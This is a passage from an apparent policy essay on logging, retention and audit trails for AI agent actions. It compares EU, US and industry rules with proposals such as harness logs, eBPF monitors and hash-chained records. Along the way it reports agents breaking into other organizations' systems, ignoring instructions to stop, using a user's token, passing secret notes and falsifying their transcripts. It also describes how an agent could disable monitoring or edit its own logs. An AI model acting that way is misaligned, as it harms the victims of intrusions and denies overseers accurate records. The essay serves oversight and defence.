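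OpenAI described much the same problem in August but chose a different solution. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop, which checking each request separately could miss. Under its new system, Private Safety Processing, automated checks compare related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI sees the type of activity flagged but not the content. It reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models.

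OpenAI's approach is better for confidentiality, and it leaves more evidence than ordinary zero data retention because the customer has to set up storage. But the stored content is an agent-side record, so a counterparty would have to request it from the company whose agent caused the harm. Anthropic's rule creates a copy that neither the agent nor its operator can edit. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the cloud provider holds that copy.

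Thirty days is enough to look for patterns of misuse as they happen, but short for an investigation. In the Australian case, OpenAI took at least 46 days to discover what its agents had done in June. A copy kept under Anthropic's rule would have expired at least 16 days earlier, unless the safety systems had flagged the session or the law required Anthropic to keep the copy.

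## What existing logging laws would and would not have preserved

Anthropic's 30-day rule is a company policy that Anthropic can change. A law can set a minimum retention period that vendors and customers cannot shorten, and several laws and industry standards already do this for some systems. They differ in who must keep records, of what, and for how long.

Three test cases make the rules easier to compare. In the first, an agent reads an object from S3, an action AWS does not log by default. In the second, an agent writes a script on its own machine, runs it and deletes it. In the third, somebody discovers an action 126 days after it happened, the same gap as between May 13 and the news report in September.

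### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The logging duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. AI in products covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after release, or to the deployer's monitoring. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it.

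Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems. One provider might log every tool call and another only the system's final recommendations.

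Two other articles determine who keeps the logs. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Baig and Kazmi, *Article 19*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). If an employer runs a hiring agent on its own servers, it must keep the logs. Six months is enough for the 126-day test, with about two months to spare.

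These duties cover only the logs that the AI system generates. AWS generates CloudTrail's entry for an S3 read, so these articles do not require the deployer to turn on data events. The read and the deleted script would leave a record only if the agent's own log included them. Article 12 also does not require anyone to store the log where the agent cannot edit it.

None of this applied to the incidents of 2026. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, and those for Annex I systems to August 2, 2028. The amendment cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, nine days before the old deadline.

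Systems already in use by the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Many agents get a new underlying model every few months, and the amendment's text on older systems does not make clear whether a new model alone counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

### General-purpose agents and internal research models

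An agent is not high-risk under the AI Act just because it can act without supervision. The agent that prepared a sales summary was not used for any purpose listed in Annex III, so Article 12 would not apply to it. If the company used the same agent to rank job applicants, the system would probably become high-risk, and the company could take on the provider's duties because it changed the system's purpose. The 2026 amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies used when approving the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but this does not make agents high-risk.

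In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, which is not an Annex III use, so the logging duties probably would not have covered them even if those duties had been in force.

Article 55 is more relevant. It took effect on August 2, 2025, and applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. The article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. It sets no retention period for ordinary logs, so the logs can be deleted before the provider discovers an incident.

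It is also unclear whether Article 55 covered the July intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and that the research model behind most of the attack was never for sale.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) makes this less certain, because it also counts a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. However, the Act defines putting a system into service for a company's own use as use "in the Union" for its intended purpose, whereas OpenAI was testing the model, possibly outside the EU. The research model therefore probably fell outside Article 55.

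Article 55 could apply to the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market, but only if the break-in was a "serious incident". The Act defines this by the resulting harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether the theft of four code repositories qualifies.

### US federal agencies

The AI Act regulates the agent's logs, while US federal rules cover the logs of systems that an agent might access. In August 2021, after the SolarWinds intrusions, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*. It specified which logs agencies had to keep, ranked them by importance and set deadlines.

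For Amazon's cloud, it listed both CloudTrail and S3's access logs in the most important category. It did not mention data events by name, but an agency with access logs would have had a record of most S3 reads. For Google Cloud, it required agencies to turn on logging of data reads. It also required them to log the text of database queries.

The deleted script would have left a partial record. The memorandum required agencies to log file access, commands and the start and end of each program on Windows, Mac and Linux machines, and to forward the entries to a central system in near real time. The entries would have survived even if someone destroyed the machine. On Windows, the memorandum also required a setting that records the code of PowerShell scripts, but a Python script's text could still have been lost.

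Agencies had to keep most of these logs for 12 months in storage designed for frequent use and another 18 months in cheaper storage. An investigator who started looking 126 days after the logs were recorded would have had more than two years before agencies could delete them.

However, the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline for the requirements' highest level, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion shows the effect of missing a deadline. The memorandum's most important category included Microsoft's audit logs with "Advanced Audit Features", an earlier name for the premium product. The deadline was August 2022, but the Commerce Department still lacked the premium license ten months later, when it learned of the intrusion.

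On May 22, 2026, OMB rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). The new memorandum criticizes the old rules for requiring agencies to keep huge amounts of data "without clear utility", which it calls neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must identify items that someone "accessed, modified, or destroyed", which covers the S3 read and probably the script's deletion, but not necessarily the script's text.

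Under the old rules, collecting so many kinds of logs and keeping a year of them ready to search probably cost more than cheap storage did. In the earlier example of a bucket with 10 million reads a day, the storage bill would level off at about $29 to $58 a month if the log were kept for 30 months, compared with $12 to $23 if it were kept for one year. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* describes new CISA guidance that encourages agencies to move older logs to cheaper storage. Under the guidance, agencies should also keep the original entries behind any AI-generated analysis, because the analysis is not itself an authoritative record.

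CISA published this guidance on August 20, 2026, and the new deadlines run from that date (Barmettler, 2026, *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*). The first deadline for reaching any level of logging is therefore December 18. Agencies had no such deadline in force during the summer, when OpenAI's agents were breaking into other organizations' systems.

The first levels also permit large gaps. At the basic level, an agency needs an inventory of at least 70% of a system's hardware and software, and usable logs for at least half of what is in the inventory. An agency could meet both minimums with logs for only 35% of the system:

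0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent acted somewhere in the system and every part was equally likely to be the target. If the logs that exist are perfect, an empty search would change the probability as follows:

| Level | Deadline | Minimum share of the system with logs | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | December 18, 2026 | 35% | 39% |
| Intermediate | February 16, 2027 | 64% | 26% |
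| Advanced | July 6, 2027 | 81% | 16% |

If investigators know which server the agent would have used, they can check whether that server had logging and ignore the average.

### Payment cards and health records

Companies that store or process payment-card data must follow PCI DSS, a private standard that card companies enforce through contracts. Requirement 10 of version 4.0.1 calls for logs of all individual access to cardholder data and every action taken with administrator rights. Each entry must identify the user, the event, the time, the origin, the affected data and whether the action succeeded. Companies must keep the logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available.

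If a company keeps card data in an S3 bucket, the default settings do not meet this standard, so the company has to turn on some form of read logging. The requirement refers to individual users, so it clearly covers an agent that works under an employee's login but is less clear about an agent with its own service account. The deleted script would leave a log entry only if it opened card data or ran with administrator rights on a machine covered by the standard.

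The main US rule for electronic health records is the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have some means of recording and examining activity in systems that contain electronic health information. It does not list the events or fields to record, so two hospitals could keep very different logs and both comply. The rule also requires organizations to keep certain documentation for six years. It is unclear whether this includes raw access logs, so some organizations keep them that long to be safe.

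HIPAA's breach rule may encourage detailed logs more than the other rules here, because a missing log counts against the hospital, as in the earlier mailbox example. Under the other rules, an organization that logged too little can more easily report that it found no evidence of access.

### How the rules perform on the three tests

| Rule | Does it reach the relevant organization? | Must it record the S3 read? | Must it record the deleted script? | Must it keep the entry for 126 days? |
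|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Only for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Only if relevant to Article 12's purposes, in the agent's log | Same as for the read | Yes, six months |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | No, only information about serious incidents | No, same limit | No period for ordinary logs |
| M-21-31, rescinded | Federal agencies | Yes | Commands and program starts, but not always the text | Yes, usually 30 months |
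| M-26-14 | Federal agencies and contractors running systems for them | Yes | Probably the deletion, but not always the text | Yes, one year |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card data | Yes, for card data | Only on covered systems, in some cases | Yes, one year |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | Probably, for health data | Depends on the organization's own rules | No clear period for logs |

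Every rule in the table that sets a clear retention period for ordinary logs passes the 126-day test. More often, the problem is that no rule applies. Hugging Face is not a federal agency or a hospital, and the code repositories the agents downloaded were not card data. An ordinary software company that stores confidential files in S3 can leave read logging off without breaking any of these rules.

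### Should companies have to publish agent traces?

The Next Web's *Hugging Face's CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants companies to disclose cyberattacks by their agents. He has also called for a law requiring them to publish the agents' traces, which are transcripts showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did.

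Published traces would have helped Hugging Face learn why the agents attacked it and check OpenAI's account of what they took. They would not have helped it identify the attacker before July 20, because OpenAI had not yet connected its agents to the attack. A duty to publish traces also does not require a company to keep them, and a company that expects to publish its traces has a reason to store fewer, so the law would also need to set a minimum retention period.

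TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI over AI* raises the objection that publishing the transcripts would probably expose details of how OpenAI's systems work. A stronger objection is that publication could harm the victims again. Transcripts can contain working passwords, stolen files and instructions for repeating an attack, and OpenAI's agents had images from ChatGPT users. Redacting such long transcripts would take a long time and might miss something. Giving the full transcripts to the affected organization and a regulator, and publishing only a summary, would provide most of the benefit with much less risk.

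California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 already require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". But Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these laws may not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Three of the four types of reportable incident require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

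The fourth type requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet. They wrote in July, before Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. That finding strengthens the evidence of deception but does little to establish a higher risk of catastrophe.

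Even when a report is mandatory, these laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to unexpected behavior and security failures that have not yet caused harm, include models that companies use only internally, and give agencies the power to investigate. To limit the burden, they suggest a short initial notice, followed by a full report after the company has contained the incident. They also warn that if only companies that assess their risks have to report, some will do fewer or weaker assessments, so they propose minimum standards for the assessments.

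A short initial notice would also help affected organizations save logs before they expire, if the law required the company to send it to them as well as to the state. None of the proposals described would make those organizations log reads.

The US government has also negotiated a framework under which companies would submit new models for review 30 days before release. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes any logging requirements. State officials have instead used their existing powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web. These demands can protect OpenAI's transcripts, but logs can still expire at the organizations its agents accessed.

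### Limits on storage under the GDPR

Under the storage-limitation principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose they are using it for requires. Access logs usually fall under this rule because they contain account names and network addresses, and transcripts can contain far more personal data.

The GDPR does not set a fixed retention period, and it recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organizations generally keep access logs for six months to a year. A company could therefore keep logs of reads for a year under the GDPR if it can explain why it needs them for that long. The long delays before OpenAI notified the Australian agencies would be a good reason.

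The AI Act does not override these limits. *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, particularly data-protection law. This exception probably does not let a company delete everything after a week, because the GDPR permits processing that a legal duty requires. But it could justify removing parts of a log that serve no monitoring purpose, such as the text of a customer's letter.

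The GDPR can also be a reason to log reads. After a personal-data breach that is likely to put people at risk, a company must notify the regulator and, where possible, estimate how many people and records the breach affected. A company that logs no reads may be unable to give a useful estimate. A few basic fields for each read are enough for this estimate, so the company could keep those for a year and delete the agent's full transcripts sooner, unless it is investigating an incident or has a legal duty to keep them.

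## Proposals for recording agent actions at the source

A software company that no logging law covers can still record what its agents read. The harness is the natural place to do this, because every tool call passes through it. If an agent opens a local file, queries a database and fetches an object from S3, the harness handles all three requests and can log them whatever the other systems' default settings are. It can also attach the agent's session to each entry, which a cloud provider can't do if the agent shares its user's login.

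The result is still an agent-side record, with the weaknesses of a transcript. But it can capture nearly all reads made through tools, while S3's logs capture none by default.

### What one logged command can hide

The harness records the agent's request to run a command, but not everything the command does. If an agent runs a script that opens 500 files, sends a summary to an outside service and schedules a job for midnight, the harness's log may contain only the command and the word "done".

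To record more, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitors the operating system instead of the harness. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the system's core, to record when the agent, or any program it started, launches another program, opens a file or connects to a network address. It also copies the agent's exchanges with its model before encryption. It links actions to the model's responses by checking which program started which, how soon an action followed a response, and whether both contain the same file name or address.

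This tool would miss the midnight job because the system's scheduler starts it, not the agent, which may have exited hours earlier. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that harness logs and AgentSight both miss such delayed effects. The paper's own tool labels each file the agent writes, and any program that later opens the file inherits the label. An investigator could then trace the midnight job back to the model exchange that produced it.

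| What happened | Harness log | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the script | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The script opened 500 files | No | Yes | Yes |
| The script contacted an outside service | No | Yes | Yes |
| The scheduler ran the midnight job | No | No | Yes |

The table shows what each tool is designed to cover, not how often it succeeds. Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two cases. They have not measured how often it loses a label or attaches one to an unrelated program. If an agent edits a settings file that many programs open, labels could spread widely, although the tool has rules to limit this.

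Both tools slow the agent slightly. AgentSight added an average of 2.9% to the time for three coding tasks, and AgentLoupe added between 4.5% and 8%. Each result comes from only three to five runs per task. Copying the agent's exchanges with the model also stores everything the agent sent, so it raises as serious a privacy problem as keeping a transcript.

Zheng and colleagues call the points they monitor "tamper-proof", which is too strong if the agent has administrator rights, because it could then turn the monitoring off. Monitoring one machine also can't capture work that happens elsewhere. If the script uses a cloud service to copy 500 files from one bucket to another, the files never reach the agent's machine. The machine's records would show a connection to the cloud service, and an investigator would again need the service's own log.

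### Elastic's collector for Cursor

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a harness-level log in daily use. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, had given hundreds of developers an AI coding agent and then realized it had no record of what the agent did. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor that can run an outside program at set points in the agent's work, known as hooks. Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines that adds a log entry at each of these points:

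| Activity | When Cursor runs the script |
|---|---|
| Shell command | Before and after |
| Call to an outside tool server | Before and after |
| File read | Before |
| File edit | After |
| Any tool call | After it succeeds or fails |
| Subagent | At the start and end |
| Session | At the start and end, and when the agent stops |

In the two months after the May 2026 rollout, Elastic collected more than 13 million entries from over 1,100 machines. The number of actions was smaller, because one shell command can produce several entries. To the company's surprise, file reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, so a log of commands alone would have missed most of this activity.

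Each log entry gives the time, user, machine, model, session, tool, command and file path. Elastic leaves out file contents, prompts and the model's responses, so an investigator could list every machine where an agent read a credentials file but couldn't see what the file contained. Agents often read such files for ordinary settings, so Elastic looks for unusual numbers of reads. If a machine normally has four a day, 20 in an hour from outside the project would be worth checking.

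The script also saves the original data that Cursor sends it, so that new fields enter the log automatically. A Cursor update could therefore add file contents to the log without anyone at Elastic deciding to collect them, and someone would have to check for this after each update.

Elastic did not want a logging fault to interrupt its developers. Its logging script approves every action before writing a log entry, and Cursor lets the action go ahead even if the script crashes. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Cursor can instead block the action when the script fails, but Elastic did not use that option.

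Two setup faults also left gaps in the logs without any warning. Cursor loads its hooks only when it starts, so machines that had received the script collected nothing until someone restarted the program. Cursor also failed to run a script whose path contained a space. A test with known reads, like the one described for Copilot, would have exposed both faults on the first day.

A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks. On a Mac, the user can also edit the log file before it leaves the machine, and an agent working under that user's account presumably could too. Elastic treats an active machine that stops sending entries as a warning sign. This check would catch someone who turned off the collector but would miss the deletion of a single line.

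### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Elastic designed its log format for its own use, while *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for all agents. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, published the first version on March 29, 2026 and a revision on August 19. The revision expires on February 19, 2027.

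The draft is far from a standard. The IETF lists Sharif's first version as an individual submission that is not assigned to any publication stream. The revision still gives August 2026 as the date the AI Act's logging duty takes effect, although the EU had postponed it the month before.

Every entry must have 12 fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identifying the entry | Its number and time |
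| Identifying the agent | The agent's identifier, software version and session |
| Describing the action | Type, details, outcome, and whether the entry came before, during or after the action |
| Showing how well the agent's identity was verified | A trust level from 0 to 4 |
| Linking the entries | The previous entry's number and hash |

A hash is a short value computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and any change to the data almost certainly gives a different one. Sharif uses hashes both to link log entries and to protect privacy. The log may not contain the raw input or output of a tool call, only hashes of them.

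An investigator could check a guess at a file's name against such an entry but could not read the name from it. In the example of the agent that read 40,000 S3 objects, the company could hash a request for each object in the bucket and look for matches in the log. This works only if the investigator can reproduce each request exactly, including any options the agent chose.

Anyone else with the log can also test guesses about an action's content. Sharif writes that nobody can recover the original data from the content's hash, which is reasonable for a long document but not for a nine-digit patient number. Such a number has only a billion possible values, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Mixing a secret key into each hash would let only the keyholder check guesses, but the draft does not require one.

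Sharif's rules also require high-risk systems to log any action that changes an outside system, moves money or delegates work to another agent before taking it. A read can be logged afterward, so a crash between the read and its log entry could leave the read unrecorded.

### What linked hashes can and cannot reveal

Each entry after the first contains the hash of the one before it:

previous hash in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1)

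SHA-256 is a standard method of computing hashes. Suppose a log has five entries and someone changes the file name in entry 3. Entry 3's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. Correcting the stored hash changes entry 4's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 5. Someone who can rewrite every later entry can still produce a consistent false log, so Sharif recommends storing a final hash for each session in a separate system that only accepts additions. Sharif also allows signatures, which someone without the signing key cannot forge.

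Suppose the agent reads a file between entries 3 and 4, but the recorder never writes an entry for it. Entry 4 still contains the correct hash of entry 3, and every link passes the check. The hashes depend only on the entries in the log, so an unrecorded event cannot affect them.

Linked hashes protect existing entries but do not make it more likely that an action is recorded. If a recorder misses 20% of reads at random, the log will cover at most 80% of them, even with a perfect hash chain.

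If the recorder numbers each call on arrival, a gap in the log's numbering will reveal any entry it then fails to write. This method can't detect calls that never reach the recorder, because they are never numbered.

Sharif acknowledges that an agent writing its own log could omit actions without outsiders detecting it. For agents with a better-verified identity, the draft recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway that passes on the agent's requests. If the gateway must save an entry before it forwards each request, no unrecorded request can get through it. The operator also has to block every other route to the service, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet in July.

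### Testing whether agents are auditable

Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor needs to know and divide it into five dimensions:

| Dimension | The auditor's question |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? |
| Lifecycle coverage | Were there retries, approvals or handoffs around the action? |
| Policy checkability | Is there enough information to decide whether it broke a rule? |
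| Responsibility attribution | Which person, agent or component was responsible? |
| Evidence integrity | Could someone have altered the record? |

They rank integrity in four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, linked hashes, and signatures. On this scale, Elastic's log files have no protection until they leave the developer's machine. Sharif's format reaches the third level, or the fourth if the recorder signs its entries.

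Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of tests. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. The findings are weaknesses such as unchecked input to tools, not missing logs, so they are only indirect evidence about auditing.

A more relevant test is that of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and records it in a signed log whose entries are linked by hashes. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which would add about 83 seconds to a day with 10,000 calls. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks chosen for the test, though a sample that small is consistent with missing up to about 6%. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 harmless calls a day would trigger 120 false alarms. A company can keep the signed log without blocking calls, and the false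 alarms help explain why Elastic only records.

The third set of tests covers what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. The method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a combined text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored 22% to 24% on a measure of agent-level attribution, while the alternatives scored at most about 4%.

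This method identifies who wrote a text but doesn't show what the agents did. If an agent read a customer file and wrote nothing about it, there is no text to analyze. The method also works only if the operator added the signal before the incident. Nian and colleagues say that it cannot check whether an agent followed the rules or repair an altered log. They developed all three tools themselves and have not yet completed an audit of a deployed system.

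They also suggest a partial way to tell whether a missing step never happened or was never recorded. If the log marks the start and end of each phase of the agent's work, a start without an end shows that something is missing. As with numbered calls, this only works for phases whose start the recorder detected.

### Citations that no longer lead to a record

A log can contain every action and still lose the information that connects its entries. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (October 2026), Yun, Kim and colleagues tested what AI models do when they analyze such a log.

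Researchers used saved runs of agents working at a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had to cite the inputs it relied on by short labels such as "in-3". In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing in-3, which a separate table identified as the bill. Without the table, an investigator can see that the account number appeared in the bill, but not that the agent cited the bill.

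Yun and colleagues gave 64 cases to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In 28 of them, nobody could establish what the agent had cited without the table, so the right answer was to say that the evidence was insufficient. The results for those 28 were:

| Model | Table supplied? | Correct and supported | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that matched the full record |
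|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made unsupported claims in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of them matched the correct answer. An investigator with only the same evidence could not tell the 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones. An evaluation that only checked answers against the full record would have counted the 22 as successes.

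Asking a second model would not have solved this, because in 11 of the 64 cases both models gave the same unsupported answer, which happened to be correct. Replacing the labels with random ones reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels was right in all 64 cases, with or without the table, because it declined to answer when the evidence was missing.

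The experiment covers one simulated bank, and the researchers removed the table on purpose, so the results do not show how often real logs lose such links. No human investigators took part. Even with the table, a citation shows only what the agent said it relied on, which may differ from what influenced it.

The main lesson for log design is to save the table with the log and include it in every export. Yun and colleagues also recommend keeping the user's actual request and the original tool calls and results, in order, and labeling the agent's explanations as generated text. A company that uses a model to read its logs should have an ordinary program check every claim about which record a label refers to. This matters in practice because both Hugging Face and the outside investigators at OpenAI relied on AI models to analyze the July intrusion.

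### Six candidate defaults

None of these sources proposes a complete set of defaults, so the set below draws on their proposals and on the gaps found in earlier incidents. The division of costs is inferred throughout. The privacy objections and replies are also inferred unless a source is named.

| Default | Gap it closes | Who pays | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unique identity for each agent, passed to counterparties | Entries that name only the user | Operators and counterparties | Sourced, except for separate pseudonyms |
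| A shared request number | Logs that two companies cannot match | Operators and counterparties | Sourced |
| Read logging for agent identities only | Reads that are off by default | The owner of the data | Inferred, with a precedent at Elastic |
| Storage the agent cannot alter | Records the agent can edit | The operator | Sourced |
| No sampling of agents' tool calls | Single actions missing from a sample | The operator | Inferred |
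| Retention tied to discovery delay | Logs that expire too soon | Every owner of a log | Periods sourced, link to delay inferred |

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each request carry the identity of the agent and of whoever it acts for. The identity company Auth0 warns in *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* that without both identities, logs can make an agent's action look like the user's own. Tallam would go further and cryptographically bind an agent's authority to the whole chain of people and agents that delegated the task.

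Identifying the agent in log entries can matter more than any other setting. Suppose a counterparty has a 90% chance of recording a read and a 90% chance of still having the entry, but only a 10% chance of tying it to the agent. Coverage is then about 0.08, and an empty search lowers the probability that the agent made the read from 50% to only 48%. If the chance of tying the entry to the agent were also 90%, the same search would lower the probability to 21%.

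The privacy objection to a permanent identity is that services could use it to track an agent, and therefore its user, across sites. The operator could instead give the agent a different pseudonym for each service and keep the table that links them. But an agent that uses someone else's token would still appear under that person's name, as an OpenAI agent did when it searched Hugging Face with a user's token on May 13, two months before the July intrusion.

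With a **shared request number**, each company that handles part of an agent's task would save the same number with its own log entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets an expensive business-class ticket. The user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all took part, and without linked records the user cannot tell which one made the mistake. In the July intrusion, an action whose time was known to within a minute would have matched about 11 of Hugging Face's log entries. A shared number would have identified the right one, if the agents had passed it on.

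Parts of this already exist. Microsoft's developer documentation shows an example agent log entry with such a number, and Auth0 recommends using one from the first authorization to the last outside call. Companies are further from agreeing on common records. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session toward forming a working group on common audit records. The IETF declined the request on July 6.

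The number could also let companies combine their records about a person. Using a new random number for each task would limit them to combining records from the same task.

One proposal is to log reads only when an agent makes them. Elastic already does this on its developers' machines, using Cursor hooks that run for the agent but not for the person typing. Doing the same in cloud storage would greatly reduce the charge for logging reads. If agents made 2% of the reads in the earlier S3 example, it would fall from $300 to $6 a month. The service would have to select log entries by identity, and the agent would need its own identity, or the filter would miss it.

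Employees could object that a log of what their agent reads also reveals what they are working on. To address this, Elastic collected no content, restricted access to a small team, and told staff before the rollout what it would collect and who could see it. The company reports no pushback on the basic idea.

**Storage the agent cannot alter.** Sharif recommends keeping two copies of the log, one for everyday searches and an append-only one controlled by someone other than the agent's operator. Regular comparisons would reveal any differences. Kühlewind and Birkholz also separate the store from the agent. The IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, has the log's operator sign the entries with a key the agent does not have. The harness should send each entry to this store immediately, because the agent may be able to edit entries still on its own machine.

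Storing the entries would cost little. Sharif estimates that an agent with 10,000 entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 GB in a year. At the storage rate used earlier, keeping a full year of entries would cost 8 to 17 cents a month.

A person's right to have their data erased is a harder problem. Sharif would replace an entry containing that data with a marker that keeps the entry's number, time and original hash but not its content. Investigators could still see that the entry had existed and why someone deleted it. They should also be able to see who approved the deletion, because an operator could misuse the procedure to hide an action.

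**Logging rules should not allow sampling of tool calls**, because sampling saves very little money. If each of Elastic's 13 million entries took 2,000 bytes, the upper end of Sharif's estimate, they would total 26 GB and cost about 60 cents a month to store. Elastic's entries may be larger, and searching them costs extra, but the cost is still small for a company with 1,100 machines.

A complete log is more intrusive than a sample, so it should contain file paths and commands, with any passwords removed, but not file contents. One short test of AgentSight produced 521 operating-system events, which the tool combined into 37. A company could store fewer of these events by recording them only on machines with sensitive data, or by keeping them for less time.

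**Retention tied to discovery delay.** Sharif recommends keeping agents' logs for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. A rule could base the period on how long companies actually take to find and report incidents. Among the 2026 cases with known dates, the longest delay was at most 136 days, so keeping logs for 180 days would leave a margin of at least 44 days, and keeping them for a year would leave at least 229. In the EU, 180 days would fall slightly short of the six-month legal minimum for high-risk systems.

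Counterparties would pay to store these logs, even though how long they need them depends on how slowly the operator acts. This is another reason to require early preservation notices. If a company strips older entries down to a few fields for privacy, as suggested earlier, it should keep the request number too. The operator would have to keep its table of agents and request numbers for at least as long as any counterparty keeps the matching entries. Otherwise, nobody could establish which agent a request number belonged to.
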